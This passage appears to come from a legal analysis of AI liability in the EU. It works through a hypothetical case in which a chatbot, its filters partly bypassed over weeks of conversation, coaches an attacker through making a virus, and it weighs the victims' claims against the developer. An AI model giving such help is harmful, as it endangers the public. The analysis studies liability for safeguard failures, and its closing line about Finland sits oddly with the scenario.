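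The agent attacks of 2026 revived the debate over AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes interviews that focus on who should be responsible for harm during testing. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the Act's penalties are fines, which do not compensate anyone.

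### The example developer after an attack in Hamburg

The example developer releases its model on 15 December 2026, six days after the new rules begin. Suppose it has not changed its filters, and the attack of September 2027 happens in Hamburg instead of Los Angeles. German law then applies to the victims who live in Germany.

The attacker's eleven weeks of conversations make the families' claim plausible, so the court can order the company to hand over its test reports, the board's summary and the outside testers' notes. The families would argue that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to coach a stranger through making a virus, and that the company knew people could partly bypass its filters. If the court doubted that they had proved the defect or the causal link, the families would ask it to apply the presumption in Article 10(4). A virologist's testimony that the model's advice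 had solved the attacker's main problem would probably show that causation was likely.

The company's best chance is to reply that no filter stops everyone and that terrorism is not a foreseeable use in the sense of the directive. The defence based on scientific knowledge would probably fail, because the company's outside testers had found weaknesses in a few weeks, and longer attacks might have shown how serious those weaknesses were. The company might also say that nobody could have tested the pathogen design, but the obstacle there was the danger of testing, which is arguably not a lack of scientific knowledge.

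The families have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. They would not have to show that another month of testing would have changed the company's decision, which would be among the hardest things to prove in California. The company could not raise the defence in Finland.
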